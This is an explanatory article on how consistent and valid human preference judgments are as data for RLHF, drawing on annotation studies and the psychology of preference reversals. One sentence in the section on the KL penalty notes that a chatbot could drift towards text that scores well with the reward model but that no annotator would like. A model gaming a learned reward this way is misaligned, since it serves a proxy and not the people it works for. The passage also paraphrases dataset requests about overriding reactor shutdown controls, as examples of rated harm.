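# How reliable verbal reports of preferences are as data for learning human values

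## Preference reports and how AI systems learn from them

Developers of AI chatbots train them partly on what people say they want. Most commonly, a person called an annotator reads a request and two answers written by language models, then marks one answer as better. These judgments form a dataset, and training on it makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind of answer annotators prefer. Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists and survey researchers were asking how well such judgments reflect what people value, and much of the evidence comes from their work.

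*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such dataset was built from annotators' scores. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Each annotator saw a conversation and two possible replies, picked a whole number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. The scale had no zero, but an annotator could mark that neither reply was valid. Three to five people judged each pair independently. The team then kept the three scores closest together, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise recorded their rounded average. For example, if four annotators gave +1, +2, +2 and −3, the team would drop the −3, average the other three to get 1.67, and record +2.

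### Report, preference, goal and value

Each of those numbers is a verbal report, meaning something a person says or marks when asked what they want, prefer or approve. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A goal is a mental representation of a desired state that guides a person's actions, whether or not they can report it. A value is something a person thinks matters and would still endorse on reflection, and it can differ from what they prefer at a given moment.

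A smoker might tell her doctor that she wants to quit, then light a cigarette that evening. What she told the doctor is a verbal report. When she lights the cigarette, she prefers smoking to not smoking, at least for the next five minutes. Her goal of quitting may still be real, which would explain the nicotine gum in her bag. But she is also acting on another goal, relief from the craving, which she might not think to mention if asked. Her value is whatever she would stand by after thinking it over calmly, perhaps her health or being around for her children. Or she may value the pleasure of smoking more than the extra years, and have told the doctor what doctors like to hear. Her statement and her smoking that evening are not enough to determine which she values more.

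An observer can infer a person's preferences from what she says, which gives stated preferences, or from what she chooses, which gives revealed preferences. The woman's stated preference, based on what she told her doctor, is not to smoke, while her revealed preference, based on the cigarette, is to smoke. Her choice does not by itself make the revealed preference the better guide to what she values.

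An annotator's mark is an answer to a question, though it somewhat resembles a choice because the annotator picks one reply over another. The question is usually about someone else's request, so the annotator did not ask for the reply and will not have to use it.

### The forms a report takes

Most training on human judgments uses pairwise comparison. Lambert (2025) begins the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the problem that what people want from a chatbot is hard to express as a rule. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert also points out that judging is much easier than writing, and someone who could not produce a good answer can often tell which of two is better. But both answers may be wrong, in which case the comparison records only which one the annotator found less bad.

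A rating puts a number on a single answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and noted particular faults, such as harmful advice. A thumbs up or down reduces the rating to a yes or no, which users can give in passing. ChatGPT has also shown users two answers side by side and asked them to pick one. Some companies train on this kind of feedback, while others only use it to compare models.

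Written instructions are also preference reports. Users state what they want when they type a request, and developers do the same when they write guidelines for annotators. Those guidelines can change how annotators judge answers. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

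Stated principles are the most general form of preference report. In Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles, such as that an answer should be truthful or should not encourage violence, and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies his book, Lambert treats it as the earliest large-scale use of AI-generated judgments in this kind of training.

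These forms carry different amounts of information. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, estimated these amounts from the NVIDIA data. The direction of a single annotator's mark provided most of the information needed to predict the majority's verdict on a pair, and the numerical scores and written reasons added only a little. This is partly to be expected, because the majority's verdict is a count of those same directions. The written reasons were more useful for predicting how strongly an annotator preferred the winner.

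### Where human reports still enter training

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without annotators' opinions. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Annotators don't need to judge correctness, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes, someone still has to decide what to reward and by how much. Developers may also want to reward style, consistency or a certain answer length.

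A single request can fall on both sides of this boundary. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. Code can easily check the first letters, but it can't check whether the poem is good.

For qualities of that second sort, AI judges have taken over much of the evaluation, largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs one to ten dollars or more, and an AI judgment less than a cent. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and add a softer item about engaging language. The judge scores the answer on each item, and a formula combines the scores. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and preferences as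 the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

All of these methods still use human reports, though some of the reports are now less directly about the answers they help to judge. People write the principles in a constitution. Experts write some rubrics, and language models write others, often from a reference answer. *JudgmentBench* notes that much of the research assumes the two kinds of rubric are about equally informative.

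Developers also still use direct human comparisons. Wang and colleagues argue for them with the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity cannot be verified by rule. They also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although these companies had the strongest models. According to Lambert, AI-generated text has largely replaced human-written text in the early stage of training, where a model imitates example answers. For preference data the picture is mixed, and leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The public does not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges. So the quality of human reports probably matters little for whether a model gets algebra right, but a good deal more for its tone, tact and handling of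 contested questions.

### From marks to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to train a model's behaviour. InstructGPT remains the standard example, partly because Ouyang and colleagues published the details. They started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but had no particular tendency to follow instructions, and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking yields several pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. The team used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

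That number gets its meaning from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They supposed that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, a judge picks A three times in four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, called the reward and written r, and the formula becomes:

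P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the reward gap in the same example is about 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the formula gives 1/1.33, or a probability of about 0.75. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 means that A is preferred about 90% of the time. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change them, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

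The gaps between a reward model's scores start out wrong, and training corrects them comparison by comparison. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. With a gap of 1.1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. If three quarters of the choices favour A, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, so training pushes the model towards that gap. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to use only the direction of each preference, so "much better" and "slightly better" count the same. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

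In the last stage the chatbot answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores the answers. No annotator labels anything at this point. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, subject to a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved, and β sets the penalty's weight. The reward model only estimates what annotators would mark, so without the penalty the chatbot could drift towards odd text that scores well but that no annotator would have liked.

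Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. This evaluation therefore relied on the same kind of preference report as the training. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

Later training methods have more stages. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, most of the reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, and reward models for general preferences are added at the end. Direct preference optimization, another popular method, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

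### Three assumptions

Treating these marks as evidence of what people want requires assumptions beyond the formula. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues identify three in the standard method: that the person has a preference between the answers, that the question captures it, and that combining many people's judgments recovers the true signal when they disagree.

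Because the scale in the NVIDIA procedure has no zero, an annotator who has no preference between two valid replies must still favor one, and the data will record a preference. Using a single number for the reward also assumes that a person's preferences are consistent. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, so no set of rewards can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the justification for a single number to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives such a number from preferences that meet a few conditions, including this kind of consistency. He thinks the preferences that RLHF deals with meet almost none of these conditions.

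Whether the question captures the preference depends on its wording and on how people read it. One annotator may take "better" to mean more informative, while another takes it to mean kinder. The contractors for InstructGPT also had to guess what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, and they could guess wrong.

The third assumption, which underlies the rule for combining scores, is that each pair has one right verdict. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with wide disagreement because they thought the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. That is sensible if annotators' scores are noisy estimates of the right verdict, but if people want different things, it removes the cases where they differ most.

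Ghafouri and colleagues regard the assumptions as a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions.

A reward gap doesn't show whether those conditions held. Suppose again that 75% of the marks favour answer A. Three quarters of the annotators might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half have no view and mark at random. The reward model learns a gap of 1.1 in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the same people the same question again. In the first case everyone would repeat their answer, and in the second about a quarter would switch.

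## Whether people give the same answer twice

In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw pairs of chatbot answers to requests from their own ChatGPT history. They used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", to mark which answer they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier marks. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

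Some of the mismatches may have been mild, because a move to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. Participants who had called an answer much better repeated their preference in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 for those who had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it led the researchers to test their models only on the strong preferences. Nearly a third of all the preferences changed within three days, even though participants were judging answers to their own requests, which should be easier than guessing what a stranger wanted.

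### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it captures what the researcher wants to measure. Asking people the same question twice tests reliability, but a measure can be reliable without being valid.

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She might compare a long technical answer about a diagnosis with a short, reassuring one, and pick the technical answer every time she is asked. If the developers wanted to know which answer would better support a frightened patient, her choices are repeatable but measure the wrong thing. Poor reliability also limits validity. If someone's choices change from day to day for no reason, any one of them is weak evidence of what that person values, though an average of many might be better.

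People repeat some judgments more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the answers in the opposite order, and every second rating was within one point of the first. Staying within one point is a looser standard than favouring the same side twice, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 68%. But it fits the idea that people find it easier to describe two texts consistently than to say consistently which they prefer.

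### Answers from people with no opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that the same people answered almost at random when interviewers returned months later, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude.

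People may give non-attitudes, which are answers with no real opinion behind them, because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers. Non-attitudes don't predict what people do, and they don't fit with the same people's answers on related topics. Even well-informed people give them when a question is new to them.

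A person with a firm opinion may still answer the same question differently the second time, because the question is vague and she reads it differently or because she has changed her mind. Changing answers are better evidence that someone has no opinion when the question is clear, the time between answers is short, and the person's answers to related questions are also inconsistent.

Annotators often have to choose between two answers even when they don't prefer either. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, examined part of a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. In some pairs both answers gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat on an exam, and in others both were wrong or irrelevant. The annotators could not reject both answers, so they had to choose at random or based on some minor detail.

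### Ratings of similar requests

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants wrote a request, saw answers from up to four chatbots, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful a request was, from 0 to 100.

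Neither dataset was a planned retest, so the team searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for requests with similar meanings. They then compared the lists to score how similar two requests were, with identical requests scoring 1. The team kept pairs that the same person had rated and that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in individual annotators' scores. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

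Both figures include differences that a perfectly consistent person could have produced. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 involved identical requests, but only 65 of those also involved identical answers. In the other 70, people had rated different answers to the same request, and the exercise was meant to draw out such differences in ratings. The team also applied the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs and found a rate of 55%. Much of that rate is probably due to people rating different answers to the same request.

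The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests. The team considered three pairs equivalent in meaning and thought the other four differed enough to deserve different ratings. In one of those four, one request asked how a school records grades, while the other asked more broadly what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The team expected annotators to rate the broader request as more harmful. Their breakdown implies that 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings differed in the direction the team thought correct.

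The three equivalent pairs provide a cleaner test. In these pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave one request 100 and its equivalent 0. The first was for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second was for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

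Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a framing effect, in which new wording alone changes the answer. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some annotators may have disagreed. Annotators rated the "override" version 15 points higher on average, perhaps because raising power output sounded more like ordinary engineering. For two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied and what degrees they hold, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

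### The same exchange on another occasion

Differences in wording or content cannot explain inconsistent ratings of the very same exchange. The team found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same answer, from the same model, to the same request, with a gap of at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example of the chatbot's answer | Ratings by one person |
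|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A repetition of the user's own words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

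A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The same person might find the reply about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. A measurement artifact is a case where the person probably misread the answer or misunderstood the task.

Nobody can directly observe whether an annotator had an opinion, so the team judged from the content. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. They thought nobody could for greetings and thanks, and they labeled all 18 such cases non-attitudes. That result therefore follows largely from how they classified the cases.

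Participants usually rated several answers at once, which could also explain the ratings of "Hello". A person who used the slider to rank the answers in view might give the same greeting 100 beside three dull replies and 10 beside three warmer ones, even if her ranking was perfectly stable.

The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the team selected them for their differing ratings and left out identical exchanges that received similar ratings. Measuring that rate requires repeats planned in advance.

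### Repeated moral choices

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) planned such repeats for a difficult moral question. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, past violent crimes and drinking habits before diagnosis. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not remember their earlier answers.

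The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their own majority answer about 34% of the time over six repeats, and about 38% over ten. By comparison, a departure rate of 6% is quite steady, while 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance.

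People also changed their answers more often when they weighed more of the features and when they took longer to decide. This suggests that the difficulty of the choices explains part of the instability, since careless people would be more likely to answer quickly.

The researchers then trained models to predict the participants' choices and compared the results for stable and unstable people. People counted as stable if they repeated their answers and models fitted to their separate sessions agreed, and as unstable if neither was true. When a model learned from one person's choices, its error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together. For the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later choices as time passed.

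Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that gives one prediction can't be right both times if a person answers the same question differently the second time. The unstable participants may have had less settled preferences to learn, so the higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned the wrong preferences.

Some changes may also have been improvements. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue but follow those that came from considered judgment, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which is which.

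The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors with real patients might be more consistent. About two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, so those who did may have been more conscientious than most.

### Random answers and answers that lean one way

One response to all this is that developers collect many judgments, so the errors should average out. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 75% of annotators truly prefer answer A to answer B, but that 20% of the marks are random. The remaining 80% reflect true preferences, and the random marks split evenly:

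0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%

Answer A is still clearly preferred, though its reward advantage in the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Random marks can shrink that advantage but cannot reverse the expected order, and collecting more marks makes the order clearer.

Now suppose instead that 40% of the marks always follow some cue that favours B. Perhaps B is longer, and some annotators pick the longer answer without reading closely. These marks contribute nothing to A:

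0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 0% = 45%

B now gets more marks than A, although three quarters of the annotators prefer A. The reward gap is −0.20, so a model trained on these marks would learn to favour B. This reversal happens whenever more than a third of the marks follow the cue.

Adding annotators makes this error more likely. The majority would still favour A by luck about 43% of the time with three annotators, but only about 16% with 101.

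Asking everyone again would not expose the problem, because nobody would change their answer if the same people followed the cue each time and the others had firm preferences. In the example with random marks, about a tenth of the answers would change. A developer who judged the two datasets by reliability alone would choose the one with the answers in the wrong order.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real annotators' inconsistency is skewed toward lower ratings of harm. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation across random selections of the same person's ratings, and they classed annotators with a high ratio as inconsistent. On average, these annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful than the more consistent annotators did.

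The team also simulated majority votes by five annotators on whether a request is harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the decision for 18.6% of the requests.

But this measure does not compare repeated answers to the same question. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones can get a higher ratio than someone who rates them all alike. Random answers could also produce some of the apparent lean. If consistent annotators give a request 80 and others place the slider at random, the random ratings will average about 50 and pull the overall rating down.

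In the simulation, keeping only the less consistent annotators also reversed the decisions on 11 requests, compared with 17 when the team kept only the more consistent ones. Any two panels of five will sometimes disagree, and the simulation doesn't show how many decisions a random half of the annotators would have reversed. The team also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so this work doesn't show whether filtering would improve a chatbot.

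Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their broader argument, including that the annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases steadily, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and content of a request. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistencies, though someone can pass an attention check and still lose interest after rating dozens of greetings.

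Another objection is that a more sophisticated reward model could account for unreliable annotators and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, and that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But they worry that a general allowance for noise treats different problems alike. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference may contain some if the wording stays the same. Telling the two apart would require repeated answers, and most widely used preference datasets contain very few.

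Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging may not remove errors that depend on wording or other conditions. The 40% example shows that this is possible in principle. They acknowledge that we don't know how often real datasets contain enough of these errors to reverse an order.

### One word, several meanings

Two annotators can each be consistent but judge different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied answers to a PRISM survey question that asked participants to describe in two to five sentences how an AI system should behave. Of the 1,500 people who answered, 49% asked for truthfulness, while only 23% asked for friendliness and support, the next most common wish.

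Most people who wanted truthfulness used plain words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who elaborated meant different things. Some wanted citations from reliable sources, and some wanted expert consensus. Others wanted to hear all sides so they could form their own opinion. Many wanted the system to admit when it was unsure, and a few wanted it to state unpopular views that they thought others would suppress.

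Annotators can answer consistently over time and still disagree with each other. Suppose a user asks whether a popular diet works. One answer reports the expert consensus with references, while another gives equal space to dissenting views and leaves the reader to decide. An annotator who trusts experts would pick the first, and one who distrusts them would pick the second. Both could sincerely say they had chosen the more truthful answer, and both would make the same choice next month. A reward model trained on the choices of equal numbers of each would score the two answers the same.

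The survey cannot show how common such conflicts are. The responses averaged 40 words, and people probably wrote down whatever came to mind first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people held each view of truth, and someone who wrote only "accurate" might accept several of these views.

The responses were also hard to interpret. When two people independently sorted a tenth of them by the values expressed, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They seem to have consistently disagreed about what some of the categories meant, as annotators do about "helpful".

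Yeh and colleagues found related differences in the Anthropic comparisons. They attributed 29% of the items on which their own annotators often disagreed to different criteria. For example, one person might prefer a direct answer while another prefers a chatbot that first asks a question. They attributed another 37% to different thresholds, where people agreed about an answer's content but not about how much its faults mattered. A clearer question could help if annotators disagree only because they read "helpful" differently, but it won't resolve disagreements between people who understand the word the same way and care about different things.

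## Preferences formed in the act of answering

Someone choosing between an apartment with an extra room and one twenty minutes closer to work may care about both space and time without ever having decided how many minutes a room is worth. If a friend asks which apartment she prefers, she has to work it out on the spot, and her answer may depend on how the friend asks. She might pick the closer apartment, yet name a higher rent for the larger one when asked what each is worth to her.

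The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people form many preferences in the act of answering, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. In a later book they edited under the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

Slovic uses a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. In this view, a preference already exists, like a body temperature, but a person may misread it. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their preferences the way they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which matches the view that people form preferences in the act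 of answering. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third view.

The woman comparing apartments wants space and a short commute, but she doesn't rank the two apartments until someone asks, so her preference is constructed. A misreport is different because the person already has a ranking, like a man who prefers thrillers but tells his book club that he prefers poetry. A constructed preference also differs from a non-attitude, where a person has nothing to base an answer on.

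### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from pairs of bets such as these:

- The safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays:

Safer bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.86

Long shot: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85

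The averages are almost equal, so a person could reasonably prefer either bet. Many people even turn down a higher average for more certainty. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call it risk aversion when someone takes a sure $800 over an 85% chance of $1,000, which is worth $850 on average.

Many people choose a safer bet over a long shot and then put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern researchers call preference reversal. If the prices reflect what the bets are worth to them, they have chosen the bet they value less.

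Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in three experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Participants chose between the bets in each pair, then priced every bet separately. The two bets above come from the experiment with real payouts, in which participants saw the amounts as points that converted to money.

| Price requested | Payouts | People | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
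|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Highest buying price | Imaginary | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Lowest selling price | Real | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is out of the times participants chose that bet. In the largest experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet.

Participants in that experiment also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Those who chose the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't, which is evidence against the explanation that they were indifferent and chose more or less at random.

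Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation for the experiment with real payouts. The 14 participants made each choice three times and set each price three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones and invited them to reconsider. The procedure also made honest pricing the best strategy. After a participant named a selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the participant received the offer, and otherwise played the bet. Someone who valued a bet at $4 but asked for $6 would miss out on a $5 offer and keep a bet worth only $4 to them.

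Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, each bet had an expected value of nine 25-cent chips. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% asked a higher price for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A gambler's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet that gambler would price higher.

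Reversals can cost money. Suppose a woman values the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $3.80, but chooses the safer bet when offered both. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.80. She would have lost $2.20 without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they drew up thirteen criticisms and possible flaws. They offered real money, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether bargaining habits affected the answers, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved differently around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Grether and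 Plott even concluded that real money made reversals more common, though economists have since questioned the measure behind that conclusion.

### How the answer scale changes the weights

Slovic's main explanation, compatibility, is that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people who price the long shot tend to start from the $16 they could win. They then adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but they adjust imprecisely and the price stays too close to $16. A choice doesn't require a dollar figure, so the odds get more weight.

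The prices in the largest experiment fit this account. On average, people asked for $3.56 more than the expected value of the long shots and 7 cents less than the expected value of the safer bets.

*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) added a fixed sum of cash as an option to test whether the prices or the choices caused the reversals. Suppose the woman in the earlier example also chooses between $5 and each of the bets. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, her choice contradicts her $6 price. If she takes the safer bet over the $5, she priced the safer bet too low. If she takes the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safer bet, her choices are circular, because she had already taken the safer bet over the long shot.

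According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, and nearly two thirds came from pricing the long shot too high. The team found the same pattern without gambling, in a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher cash price on the later one.

If matching units cause the reversals, prizes that aren't money should reduce them. In another experiment that Slovic describes, replacing the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to local cinemas reduced reversals from 41% to 24%. Matching units therefore seem to explain a good part of the effect, but not all.

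Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they chose between bets and priced them. Participants looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing. They also looked longer at whichever number was at the top of the screen, but the layout had no significant effect on their choices or prices. The study therefore doesn't show that looking at a number gave it more weight, though with only 24 participants it could have missed a small effect.

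Kim and colleagues represent the change in weights with a simple formula for a bet that pays an amount a with probability p:

value = p × a^α

Each bet's score is its probability times its amount raised to the power α, so a higher α gives the amount more weight relative to the probability. One pair of bets in the study offered an 84% chance of $20 or a 24% chance of $70, each worth $16.80 on average. If α is 0.8, the safer bet scores 9.2 and the long shot 7.2. If α is 1.2, the safer bet scores 30.6 and the long shot 39.3. A person whose α is below 1 when choosing and above 1 when pricing will choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, so a model that learned α from her prices would predict the wrong choice.

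### Lives, clean air and wording

Reversals also occur when the options involve moral or public values. In one problem Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers imply that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

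Compatible units can't easily explain that gap. Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people choosing between options lean towards whichever is better on the most important feature, partly because that choice is easy to justify. To fill in the missing number, they have to work out how much money a life is worth. In another experiment, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer.

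Framing effects differ from reversals in that only the description changes, not the method. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. People choose differently even though the facts are identical. The two requests about a reactor's boron controls, which annotators rated differently, may be another example. But people may reasonably read something into a choice of words. A patient may hear a doctor's mention of deaths as a warning, and responding to that isn't necessarily inconsistent.

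### When ratings and rankings disagree

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to ask for ratings or comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Some annotators rated each answer by itself from 1 to 7, while others saw the two answers together and picked the better one or called them equal. The team converted each pair of ratings into a verdict, so a 5 and a 4 became a win for the answer rated 5. The two methods gave the same verdict for only 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 33% expected if ratings and comparisons were unrelated.

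The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Some of the ties probably arise because the scale is coarse. Someone who slightly prefers one answer might still give both a 6.

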